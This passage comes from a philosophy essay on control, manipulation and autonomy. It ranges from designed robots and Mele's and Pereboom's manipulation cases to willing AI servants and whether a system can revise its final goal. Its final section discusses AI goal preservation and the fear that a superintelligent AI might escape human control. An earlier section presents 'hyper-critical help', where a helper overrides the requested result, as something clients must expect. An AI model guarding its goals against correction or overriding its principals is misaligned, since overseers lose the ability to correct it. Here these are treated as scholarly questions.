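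It matters whether she also knows which situations will arise. If she doesn't, she has chosen the robot's policy but not what it will do on a given day. If she does, she can work out in advance everything the robot will do, and she could have written different responses to get a different result. She then doesn't need information from the kitchen or the power to intervene, because she already knows what will happen there and there will be nothing to correct.

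This designer controls what the robot does, because she aims at certain results and reliably gets them, having allowed for every disturbance beforehand. Engineers do something similar on a small scale when they make a heating system respond to the outdoor temperature before the room cools. So the claim that control requires feedback is too strong. People need feedback because they can't foresee everything, but perfect foresight would serve the same purpose. A designer with perfect foresight would also know whether she would later change her mind, so her inability to intervene after building the robot doesn't show that she controlled it only while building it.

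The designer controls the robot because she could have built it differently and chose this version for its results. Foresight alone isn't enough for control, since a neighbour who could predict the robot's every move but had no part in building it wouldn't control it.

Many people feel that such a robot is only a puppet. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) describes two opposed intuitions about autonomy. One is that an agent is less autonomous when its surroundings determine what it does, and the other is that an agent following a preconceived internal plan is a mere puppet. Boden thinks they can be reconciled. Dennett agrees with Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, but adds that loving them includes protecting them from anyone who would use them. Dennett thinks people need to keep their thinking private to do this, though they don't need to be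 absolutely unpredictable. A robot lacks this protection if its designer knows all of its thinking in advance.

But the case shows only that the designer has control, not that the robot has none. If she made the robot look at the table and respond to what it sees, her plan works because the robot corrects for whatever it finds, and she relies on it as the captain relies on the person at the wheel. The robot would have no control only if she had made it play back a fixed, ballistic series of movements.

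The case is also very unrealistic. With 40 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen instead of three, there are 2⁴⁰ situations, about 1.1 trillion. A designer who wrote one response per second would need roughly 35,000 years. For Covrigaru and Lindsay, one mark of autonomy is that a system copes with more variety than anyone could have anticipated in detail, and Wan and colleagues complain that the European design covered only expected failures. According to Bortolotti's report on a 2019 talk by Dennett and Keith Frankish, the two philosophers contrasted a drone whose architecture is fixed with one that develops new detectors and controllers of its own. The second drone's designer would have to foresee what the drone will learn to recognise as well as what it will meet.

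Real designers write general rules and leave the machine to apply them, so they are more like the marksman than the all-foreseeing designer. Evolution is even less like that designer, since it has no foresight. So even if perfect foresight gives control, it doesn't follow that whatever gave people their goals controls them. The harder cases are those in which somebody implants a goal in a person to get a particular result.

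### Control shared by level

If both the designer and the robot can have control, it makes sense to ask what each controls. When an employer tells a driver to get a parcel to a customer by noon, the employer sets the delivery and the driver decides how to drive. Each controls part of what happens, so we don't have to choose only one of them as having control.

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair, τ = (α, *g*), of an action α and its result *g*. In closed delegation the client specifies the action completely, as when the employer dictates every turn. In open delegation she might specify only the result and let the driver plan how to achieve it. They think some openness is unavoidable with an autonomous agent, since it must at least monitor and adjust its own movements. Openness is also useful because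 the client often doesn't know enough about local conditions to specify more.

One can find out who controls each level by asking who would correct a disturbance there.

| Level | Disturbance | Who or what corrects for it |
|---|---|---|
| What to deliver, and by when | The customer asks for 11 o'clock instead | The employer |
| The route | A flood closes the bridge | The driver |
| The truck's position on the road | A cyclist wobbles | The driver |
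| The gear | The road gets steeper | The automatic gearbox |

Dennett makes a related point about drones. A drone can move in several independent ways, such as climbing, turning and rolling, and its operator needs a separate control for each. She can't control any movement that lacks one. The employer has something like a single control, which sets the parcel and the time, so she can't use it to avoid the cyclist. The person who ordered tea has even less influence over the plates, because she doesn't know they are there.

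Sharing control by level suits the tea-making robot well. The robot controls how it clears the table, and the person controls whether it makes tea at all. The objector is right about the upper level but wrong to conclude that the robot has no control at the lower one. Calling off the tea also calls off the clearing, but that doesn't make the upper level the only one that counts, because cancelling a job isn't the same as steering it. And the person can cancel only if she can still reach the robot, so her power to cancel depends on the authority she has kept rather than on having set the goal.

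Helpers sometimes make decisions at the client's level. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe helpers who do more than they were asked, or who reach the requested result by a different plan. In the most extreme case, which they call hyper-critical help, the helper serves an interest the client hadn't considered and doesn't deliver the requested result. For example, if the parcel contains insulin and the customer is away, the driver might take it to a pharmacy with a fridge instead of leaving it on a hot doorstep. She would be making a decision at her employer's level for her employer's benefit. Falcone and Castelfranchi think clients must expect this, because agents obey less promptly and passively as they get better at solving problems.

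They also ask who checks that the job has been done. The client can check herself, leave it to the helper, give the job to a third party, or let nobody do it. Checking matters because it is how information gets back to the client. An employer who never finds out whether her parcels arrive can set deliveries every morning, but she has no more control over where they end up than the marksman has over his bullet.

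## Agents whose goals were implanted or designed

Two tea-making robots could run the same planner, hold the same goals and respond alike in any kitchen, yet differ in their histories. One might have come to prefer trays to tables after months of broken cups, while an engineer copied that preference into the other this morning. On the present-structure view, the two robots have the same self-control because they work the same way now. On the origin view, the second robot may only be carrying out the engineer's preference.

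Philosophers usually test this disagreement with stories in which somebody tampers with a person's values. These stories are about moral responsibility, which requires more than the control of behaviour in the five-step argument. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* defines free will as the ability of persons to control their conduct in the strongest way that moral responsibility requires. A fox controls its behaviour when it kills a hen, but it doesn't deserve blame. A story can therefore show that somebody lacks the control needed for responsibility without showing that she has lost control of her behaviour.

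### Frankfurt's version of the present-structure view

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug, but he also wants the craving not to move him, so he acts against his own will when he gives in. On Frankfurt's account, an agent acts freely if she wants to be moved by the desire she acts on.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as saying that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt's only other condition is that the person's desires and attitudes fit reasonably well with the rest of his mind. A sudden urge to bark at strangers would probably fail this condition, but a complete set of new values might meet it.

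### Values replaced overnight

Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth is a well-known challenge to views like Frankfurt's. In the version retold in *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024), Ann is an industrious graduate student, while Beth works less but is thriving in her own way. The dean of their department can't tolerate this, so he hypnotises Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Beth now wants to study, and as *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) points out, she also wants to have that desire. She passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Ann does, yet it's natural to think that her diligence, unlike Ann's, is the dean's doing rather than her own.

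*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, also quotes a more violent pair of cases from Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he tortured animals half-heartedly, so he set out to become wholehearted about it and succeeded. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, sees that the desire fits her values perfectly, works out a plan and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killings but that Sally isn't responsible for killing George.

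Sally controls her behaviour throughout the afternoon. She sets subgoals, and if George went out she would presumably wait for him to come back. The psychologists do nothing more once she wakes up, so they are like the marksman after he has fired. The verdict that she isn't responsible therefore concerns only the more demanding kind of control.

Mele concludes that history matters to responsibility. He proposes that an agent isn't responsible for an action if all four of these things are true:

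1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators recently and suddenly transformed his values so that the action attracted him. He didn't consent to this and isn't responsible for it.
4. As a result, either he can't bring himself to do anything else, or he can do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave him.

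This rules out one kind of past without requiring an agent to have a past at all. Mele is cautious because of some imaginary agents who have no past. One is Athena, who comes into existence by magic with beliefs and values, and who can shed any of those values. Mele thinks that Athena, if she is possible, shows that an agent can be responsible for its first action. Others are "minutelings", cloned human bodies that scientists keep unconscious until they are fully grown. The scientists then give each one a copy of somebody's psychology, and it lives for at most a minute. Mele takes no side on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides.

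The robot with the copied preference is like a minuteling if the engineer switched it on for the first time this morning. If it had spent months learning to prefer tables, it is more like Sally. But Mele's second condition would still exclude the robot unless it was responsible for its old preference, and a household robot probably isn't responsible for anything.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion, that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, and Frankfurt's account suits them because a person's desires can still fit together in a deterministic world.

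In each of Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, summarises them:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more egoistic. He wouldn't have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at birth so that he would often reason egoistically.
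3. Nobody programmed Plum, but he grew up in a community that encouraged egoistic reasoning.
4. Plum had no especially egoistic upbringing. He lives in an ordinary deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature lead him to reason egoistically and kill White.

Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. For example, he responds to reasons, and his action accords with his desires about his desires. Pereboom argues that no case differs in a relevant way from the next, so if Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, he isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond his control determine what he decides in all four cases.

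In Cases 2 to 4, Plum plainly controls his behaviour, since nobody else is steering him while he acts. Case 1 is less clear. McKenna quotes an older story by Richard Taylor in which a physiologist has wired a man to an instrument whose buttons produce volitions. One button makes the man want to raise his hand, another to kick, and another to squeeze a trigger. Taylor calls the man a puppet. The physiologist decides every movement, so the man neither controls his behaviour nor is responsible for it. In Case 1, by contrast, the neuroscientists press only one button and let Plum do the rest, but they could press it again at any time.

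Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation stops Plum from exercising intentional agency at all. If so, Case 1 bears on both kinds of control. Turyn makes the milder claim that Plum keeps his ability to decide based on reasons but the manipulation masks it, just as bubble wrap stops a glass from breaking while the glass remains fragile. Ordinary determinism does not mask this ability, so Turyn thinks it differs from manipulation in a relevant way, and places that difference between Case 1 and Case 2.

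This fits Case 1 well, because somebody interferes with Plum's reasoning just as he begins it. Sally is harder to treat this way, because the psychologists left her ability to reason intact and changed the values she reasons from.

### Mele's designed zygote

In another of Mele's cases, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. The universe is deterministic, and she knows its exact state and all its laws. She works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about, so she creates that zygote. Ernie grows up to be rational and unusually self-controlled, and 30 years later he decides, after careful thought, to do what Diana wanted.

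Like the kitchen robot's designer, Diana has perfect foresight, but she designs a person, Ernie. Her plan depends on Ernie's own deliberation, so he controls his behaviour even though she controls the outcome. Whether he is responsible is a separate question, and many people think he isn't.

| Case | What others do while the agent acts | Control of behaviour | Control needed for responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
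| Taylor's wired-up man | Press a button for every movement | No | No |
| Plum, Case 1 | Press one button before he deliberates, and could press it again | Disputed | Disputed |
| Plum, Cases 2 to 4 | Nothing | Yes | Disputed |
| Sally | Nothing | Yes | Disputed; Mele says no |
| Ernie | Nothing | Yes | Disputed |

Control of behaviour, the third column, depends on what is happening now, not on the agent's past. The past affects it only through what it leaves behind, such as a robot's knowledge of which cups break easily, and a perfect copy of that knowledge is just as useful in the same kitchen. So two robots with the same organisation and surroundings can't differ in control of behaviour because of their pasts. If they differ in another kind of control, it must be something like the one in the last column.

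### The argument the cases share

De Marco and Cyr set out the reasoning that these cases have in common. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. The manipulated agent lacks the control needed for responsibility.
2. No relevant difference separates the manipulated agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. So the ordinary agent lacks that control too.

This is an awkward argument for the origin view. Premise 1 suits the view, because Ernie seems to lack something due to who planned his goals. But under premise 2, people whose goals nobody planned are no better off than Ernie. Anyone who thinks that designed systems lack this control and ordinary people have it must accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. *Zygote Argument Remixed* notes that Mele, who devised the zygote case, doesn't accept the argument's conclusion.

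Determinism may not be the reason these agents seem to lack responsibility. De Marco and Cyr adapt a story of Mele's about Paru, whose manipulators change her values much as Sally's did. Her world isn't deterministic, and until the last moment she might kill her neighbour Peter, kill his twin Pecker, or fall unconscious. She kills Peter, yet she seems no more responsible than Sally. On Mickelson's similar diagnosis, Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself, which is a matter of luck and not of deterministic laws. This is close to Galen Strawson's argument that responsibility would require an impossible regress of self-creation.

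The intuition behind premise 1 may also not be widely shared. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases don't support the argument.

De Marco and Cyr report a dilemma from the philosopher Stephen Kearns. If manipulation is what removes the victim's responsibility, then premise 2 is false, because ordinary people differ from the victim in not having been manipulated. If something else removes it, there should be equally convincing cases without manipulation, but Kearns describes some causally determined agents who don't seem to lack responsibility. This challenges Pereboom's argument, but compatibilists still have to explain what about manipulation makes the difference.

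### Accepting that the manipulated agent has control

McKenna prefers to deny premise 1. He calls this approach the hard line and defended it in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). According to De Marco and Cyr, he takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. In Case 4, an open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible, so she should be undecided. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should still be undecided when she reaches Case 1.

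Suppose someone starts out 95% sure that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, but only 50% sure in Case 4. If she is certain that all four cases have the same answer, she can't keep both figures. That certainty doesn't determine which one she should change, so Pereboom needs an independent reason for trusting the verdict on Case 1 more. McKenna seems right about this, though his point only leaves the two sides even.

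He also points to real people who change radically without foreseeing it, such as some new parents and religious converts. A convert who gives away her savings is responsible for doing so, even if she would have laughed at the idea a month earlier. The comparison with Sally isn't perfect, because a convert has usually had some chance to question her new values as they took hold.

In 2004, McKenna suggested that a manipulated agent like Sally is just as responsible for what she does as a similar unmanipulated agent, but is responsible for fewer things. On this view, Chuck is responsible for killing people and for making himself a killer, whereas Sally is responsible only for killing George. That would explain why she seems less guilty overall, without denying that she had control when she killed him.

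The hard line is easy to apply to a system that somebody designed from the start, because the system couldn't have chosen its first values, whoever supplied them. Mele quotes McKenna making this point about small children, whose starting values are "just dumb luck." Mele resists with the example of Mickey, a nice little boy who wakes up with a rascal's values and gleefully does something unkind. Blaming Mickey seems unfair, partly because he had already learned from his actions and so had a small share in shaping his old values. This objection doesn't apply to a robot on its first day, because it has no earlier values that it could have helped shape.

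### Making the mechanism one's own

Compatibilists who are unwilling to take the hard line can reject premise 2. One way is to say that manipulation bypasses an agent's ability to examine her values and decide whether to keep them. This explains what went wrong with Sally, who never got the chance. But as De Marco and Cyr point out, it doesn't distinguish Ernie from anyone else, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities to bypass.

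John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require something more positive. They say that an agent must own the mechanism that produces her action, such as her practical reasoning, and that she comes to own it by taking responsibility for it. Mele quotes their three conditions:

- She sees herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world.
- She sees herself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.
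- She bases both beliefs, in an appropriate way, on her evidence.

The third condition concerns the agent's history. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, because he doesn't own the mechanism that the neuroscientists' intervention produced. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the interference comes only at the start of his life.

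Ernie passes this test in much the same way. Although Diana foresaw every lesson he would learn, he still had to learn them. As a small boy he presumably learns that pushing other children makes them cry and adults cross with him, and he gradually comes to see himself as someone others can fairly blame.

A clever enough robot could do the same, but not immediately, so on this account being designed delays ownership but doesn't prevent it. The robot's makers might install the belief that it is answerable for any cups it breaks, but at first it would have no experience to support that belief. After a month of breaking cups and hearing complaints, it would have that experience.

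Mele asks why the month should matter if the robot's view of itself was the same all along. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly replace this belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would say he isn't responsible for his good deed merely because surgeons gave him that belief.

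Phil's case is good evidence that the origin of an agent's self-image matters less than Fischer and Ravizza claim. It is weaker evidence about the origin of values, because the kindness that gets Phil out of bed on a Saturday was his before the operation. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer continues to defend a positive requirement and also argues that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

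### Somebody else's intention

Another way to reject premise 2 is to appeal to the fact that somebody else meant the agent to act this way. Diana chose Ernie's zygote to get a particular result from him, whereas nobody chose ours for such a purpose. This reply captures the feeling that Ernie and Sally are other people's tools.

The usual test is to remove the manipulator and keep everything else the same. In a case that De Marco and Cyr call Natalie, a freak electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman's values overnight, just as the psychologists changed Sally's, and she kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible either, she can't be excused because of anyone's intention. The philosopher Xiaofei Liu argues that such cases favour the view that manipulators matter. De Marco replies in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that the cases give no reason to switch to that view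 from the view that bypassing matters.

The same test has a different result for Ernie. If the zygote forms by chance instead of by Diana's design, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and anyone who isn't already an incompatibilist will probably hold him responsible. So intention seems to matter little in Sally's case, where the overwriting of her old values is enough to excuse her, but it may be the only reason Ernie seems excused. Our dislike of Diana may also distort our judgement of him. Mele has suggested testing this by making her insane, and therefore not responsible herself, and seeing whether Ernie still seems excused.

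The intention view is the least favorable of these replies to designed systems. It implies that a robot assembled by lightning could be responsible for what it does, while an identical robot from a factory might never be, however long it lived. Its defenders also need to say how specific the maker's intention must be. Diana plans a single act, but a manufacturer only wants its robots to make tea in kitchens it will never see, and parents want their children to be kind. If such general intentions removed responsibility, most well-brought-up adults would not be responsible for what they do.

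| Reply | Sally | Natalie | Ernie | A clever robot on its first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hard line | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
| Bypassing removes responsibility | Not responsible | Not responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
| Ownership comes with experience | Not at first | Not at first | Can be responsible | Not yet |
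| Another's intention removes responsibility | Not responsible | Can be responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible for what its maker planned |

### Artificial beings designed to want to serve

A practical version of the same dispute is whether people may build willing servants. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen asks whether we could ethically use robots with roughly human intelligence as unpaid labour. Most of the few philosophers who had discussed this thought it would be a new form of slavery. Petersen defends such use, even in the controversial case where designers make the robots want to serve. A typical objection is that the same reasoning would permit genetically engineering humans to be eager servants. Petersen replies that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the explanations that work for humans don't apply to robots.

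Bales argues against willing servitude even under conditions that make it hard to object to. His AI servants are about as clever as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted only to serve since they came into existence, so their makers had no earlier values to overwrite. This makes them more like Ernie than like Beth.

One of Bales's objections to AI servants is that their desires all derive from other people's. A servant wants to vacuum, for example, because somebody else wants a clean room. Bales compares this with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Bales thinks such a life shows a lack of self-respect, and that the AI servant's case is worse because even the most servile human has some desires of her own. Eric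 Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza also argue that AI servants would lack self-respect. As Bales describes their argument, it focuses on servants willing to give up their existence for trivial human desires, so it doesn't cover servants who would refuse to do that. Chomanski, in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), also opposes building obedient servants with human-level intelligence, but according to Bales he thinks the wife's problem is obsessiveness, not servility.

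Bales's other objection concerns where the servants' desires came from. He thinks makers disrespect a creature's agency when they shape its desires purely to suit themselves. But he doesn't think that being designed always impairs autonomy. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him, and he thinks a maker can choose a creature's goals for the creature's good and leave it substantial freedom in how to pursue them.

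He also draws on Mele's earlier work, in which makers compel a being to have a desire if the being is practically unable to shed it. All the desires of Bales's servants are like this. Human beings may start life with a few such desires, such as wanting food and warmth, but they have many others that they can shed.

Two variations separate these objections. Suppose a storm scrambles a robot's memory, and it wakes up wanting only to please the family it lives with. Its desires are servile, but nobody disrespected it by creating them. Now suppose a factory builds a robot that loves folding laundry for its own sake, because laundry robots sell well. It doesn't care what anybody else wants, so only the objection about origins remains. If this robot could grow bored with laundry and take up gardening, it would be hard to say what a baker's daughter who grows up loving bread has that the robot lacks.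 Whether a system can shed its desires seems to matter more than who supplied them. This fits what Bales calls Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy of value openness, under which designers leave an AI free to develop its own values.

Defenders of Petersen's view can reply that a happy servant has no complaint, since it probably wouldn't have existed otherwise. Bales answers with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all. Bales also imagines a husband who changes his wife's order at a restaurant while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier. This can be wrong even if she ends up no worse off. Both examples suggest that people can wrong someone without making them worse off. But Bales admits that he may be projecting human concerns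 onto beings for whom autonomy matters less.

Willing servants can still control their behaviour. A servant that vacuums a house chooses which room to do first and steers around the cat. It might even be responsible for carelessly breaking a vase. In Castelfranchi's terms, it has plenty of executive autonomy but little goal autonomy, because it has no independent goals by which to judge an order. Bales asks whether the servant's life is its own and whether its makers wronged it, which goes beyond both kinds of autonomy.

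Systems that acquire their goals by machine learning may not count as designed from the start. Bales notes that training might amount to brainwashing if it changes desires an AI already has, though he sets this possibility aside. Such an AI would be more like Beth than Ernie. But it probably wouldn't meet Mele's second condition, because a half-trained system has had little time to become responsible for its values. The closest human comparison may be Mike, a little rascal in another of Mele's stories, whose manipulators give him a nice boy's values while he sleeps. Mele is strongly inclined to deny that Mike is responsible for the kind act he performs the next day, although Mele's four conditions don't apply to a child that young.

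## The regress of goals and the revision of final goals

A child wants food, warmth and company before she can choose anything, and she picks up most of her early ambitions from the people around her. So premise 2 of the origin argument, that somebody or something else set the final goal, seems as true of people as of the tea-making robot. Anyone who uses this premise to argue that robots don't control themselves has to explain why people do.

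### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that people can't be responsible for what they do because they can't have made themselves. He calls this the Basic Argument. In a shortened form, it runs:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for the action, she must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in some crucial respects.
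3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded.
4. She could choose this only if she already had some principles to choose by, such as values or preferences. Call them P1.
5. She must then have chosen P1 too, for which she needed earlier principles, P2.
6. The same is true of P2, and so on without end.

So nobody is truly responsible for anything, because that would require completing an infinite series of choices.

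Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that would make it intelligible to send people to heaven or hell for what they did. He thinks that without it, punishing people for their actions is no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair. He doesn't deny that people can change themselves, though he suspects that North Americans exaggerate how much. A man may resolve to become more patient and succeed. But his wish to be patient and his ability to keep a resolution depend on what he was already like, and that depends ultimately on his heredity and early experience. He isn't responsible for those, or for any part that chance played.

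The same regress arises for goals. To choose a goal for a reason, a system needs another goal or a standard, such as usefulness, to choose by. If the choice is the system's own only when it has also chosen that other goal or standard, it needs a still earlier one to make that choice, and so on without end, so it can never start choosing.

An engineer who wants her robot to be the true author of its goals might give it no goals, only a list to choose from: tea, laundry and gardening. The robot would have no reason to prefer any of them, so it would do nothing. If she added a rule, such as picking whatever the household needs most, the standard would come from her, and if she had the robot roll a die, the choice would be random. A newborn child faces the same problem in choosing her first goals.

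If self-control requires self-made first goals, then neither people nor machines have it. The regress applies regardless of what a system is made of. The regress also undermines Wan and colleagues' claim that only living organisms are truly autonomous, because a bacterium that evolved to seek sugar didn't choose to seek it.

Defenders of the origin view could require only that first goals not come from another agent, a requirement that people would meet and robots would not. This avoids the regress, but it assumes that an agent loses control when its goals come from someone else's purpose, and the manipulation cases gave little reason to accept that.

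### Ways out of the regress

One could accept the conclusion. Strawson reports that his argument convinces almost all his students and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for what they do as long as nothing like a threat, a compulsion or a hypnotist's command makes them do it. Strawson replies that people still aren't responsible for the way they are. He notes that many compatibilists admit this but don't think the stronger kind of responsibility is worth discussing.

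In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman disputes the argument, claiming that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it. For example, we may excuse a cruel man because of his terrible childhood, yet praise a woman whose generosity has always come easily to her. If common sense is divided like this, it can't provide much support for step 2.

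Accepting the conclusion is less attractive for self-control than for responsibility, because we would still need a word for what a homing torpedo can do that a bullet can't. The Basic Argument also doesn't establish the conclusion for self-control, since a fox can control its behaviour without being responsible for anything.

The philosopher Robert Kane tries to stop the regress by requiring only that some of a person's choices be self-forming. As Strawson describes his view, people make themselves in moments of struggle, typically between duty and desire. The effort of will is partly undetermined, so the person's existing character doesn't fully explain the result. Suppose a woman finds a wallet with £200 in it on the day her rent is due. She hands it in after a struggle, and this makes her a little more honest. Later she returns a lost phone without hesitating. On Kane's view she is responsible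 for that too, because earlier choices like handing in the wallet made her who she is.

Strawson asks why she isn't merely lucky. He adds that if responsibility requires determinism to be false, we can never know whether anyone is responsible, because nobody can show that determinism is false. Kane's defenders could answer that she had her own reasons for both options, so either choice would be hers. That seems fair, but it doesn't give her more control. Control requires reliability, and a woman who would hand in the wallet on half of such occasions is less reliable than one who always does what she thinks best.

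A better response is to stop looking for a first choice and ask how much a system can revise what it started with. On this view, self-control grows by degrees. Take Nora, whose mother is a surgeon:

| Age | What Nora decides | The standard she uses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | To become a surgeon | Being like her mother |
| 20 | To give up surgery, which she dislikes, but stay in medicine | Enjoying her work, and relieving suffering, which her mother always said was the point of medicine |
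| 26 | To leave medicine and work on clean water | Relieving suffering, now that a year in a clinic has shown her how much illness dirty water causes |
| 40 | To work part-time | Relieving suffering, weighed against time with her children |

Nora always judges her goals by a standard she already has. At 20 she rejects her mother's career partly because of a value she learned from her mother. At 26 her standard stays the same and only her knowledge changes. At 40 she has to weigh two things she cares about, and neither settles how much the other should count. She can question any of her standards by using the others, but not all of them at once.

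Nora has more control over her goals at 40 than she had at 8. As a child she could do little except keep her ambition or lose interest in it. Now she can notice that an ambition no longer serves what she cares about, compare it with others and replace it. Strawson could still correctly trace each decision back to what she was already like, so she is no more self-created than she was at 8.

### Wheeler's conditions for machines

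A similar scale can be applied to machines. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, starts from three conditions that he takes from Boden, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The system's own experience shapes the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, so two machines that start out identical can come to behave differently.
- These mechanisms arise within the system and don't come from an outside design. For example, simulated birds form flocks although each one only follows three simple rules about its neighbours.
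- The system can reflect on these mechanisms and change them.

Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous machine must also arrive at its own life-plan and modify it in light of experience and evidence. People who fear a superintelligent AI with goals of its own have this kind of autonomy in mind. He admits the condition raises hard questions, such as what makes a life-plan the machine's own and whether the machine would have to be conscious.

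He suggests starting with the smaller question of whether a machine could add new values, desires and beliefs to the set that governs its behaviour. He thinks Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities on new evidence, might make this possible. Suppose the robot is 20% sure that its household cares more about quiet than about early tea. Somebody then complains about the kettle at six in the morning. The chance of a complaint was 0.8 if the household cares more about quiet and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the robot should now be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 67% sure that the household cares more about quiet.

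The complaint may now lead the robot to stop making early tea, but only because the robot already had the goal of doing what the household prefers. So Bayesian inference can let a machine do about as much as Nora did at 26, when she learned something new about how to meet a standard she already had.

One might object that Nora didn't get much further herself. Perhaps relieving suffering was her final goal from the age of 20, and surgery, medicine and clean water were only subgoals. If so, most of her story shows how people revise their means, and it remains unclear whether a person or a machine can revise a final goal.

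### Why a system might keep its final goal

Omohundro counted protecting the final goal among the subgoals that suit almost any system. Häggström (2021) explains the mechanism in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A system that considers changing its goal needs a criterion for deciding which goal is better, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that criterion is its current goal.

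Suppose the robot wants to make as much tea as possible and considers taking up gardening instead. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 1,000 pots of tea this year. If it switches, it expects to make none and to weed 300 flower beds. Keeping the goal is better when measured in pots of tea. Switching would be better if the robot counted flower beds, but it has no reason to count those until it has switched.

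Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument. He also gives another version, in which only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal, and no goal is higher than the final one. Like Strawson's regress, the finality argument assumes that choosing a goal for a reason requires a prior standard. Strawson concludes that nobody can choose their first standard, whereas the finality argument's conclusion is that nobody can have a reason to give up their final goal.

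Even on this reasoning, a system may sometimes have a reason to switch. Häggström imagines a far more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy paperclips if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this argument holds under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer theory that its supporters developed partly to protect agents against blackmail. The new goal would be real, because if the captor later disappeared, the former maximiser would have no reason to switch back.

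*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues instead that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal doesn't mean failing to pursue the goal it currently has. If the robot gives up tea at noon, it pursues tea until noon and gardening afterwards, so it never neglects its goal. This seems right if the robot's interest in tea fades. But if the robot decides at 11:59 to switch, it still wants tea when it decides, and the decision works against that goal. So the finality argument still holds for systems that treat changing a goal as one of their options and consider the effects in advance.

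People look like an obvious counterexample. Totschnig describes a woman who devotes years to a political cause and then leaves it for her family. He reports the usual reply that evolution and society left people with a muddle of competing desires, so she never had a truly final goal. Häggström argues similarly that if a paperclip maximiser ever decided that ecosystems were worthier, this would show that its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

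This reply could make the finality argument true by definition, since any change of final goal would prove that the old goal wasn't final. To avoid this, we need to say what a system's final goal is before we see whether it changes. An engineer can do this for a simple planner by reading the goal in its code. Identifying a person's final goal is much harder, and Häggström leaves open whether people have final goals at all.

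### General intelligence and fixed goals

The finality argument matters to people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. They often combine the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might have making paperclips as its only final goal.

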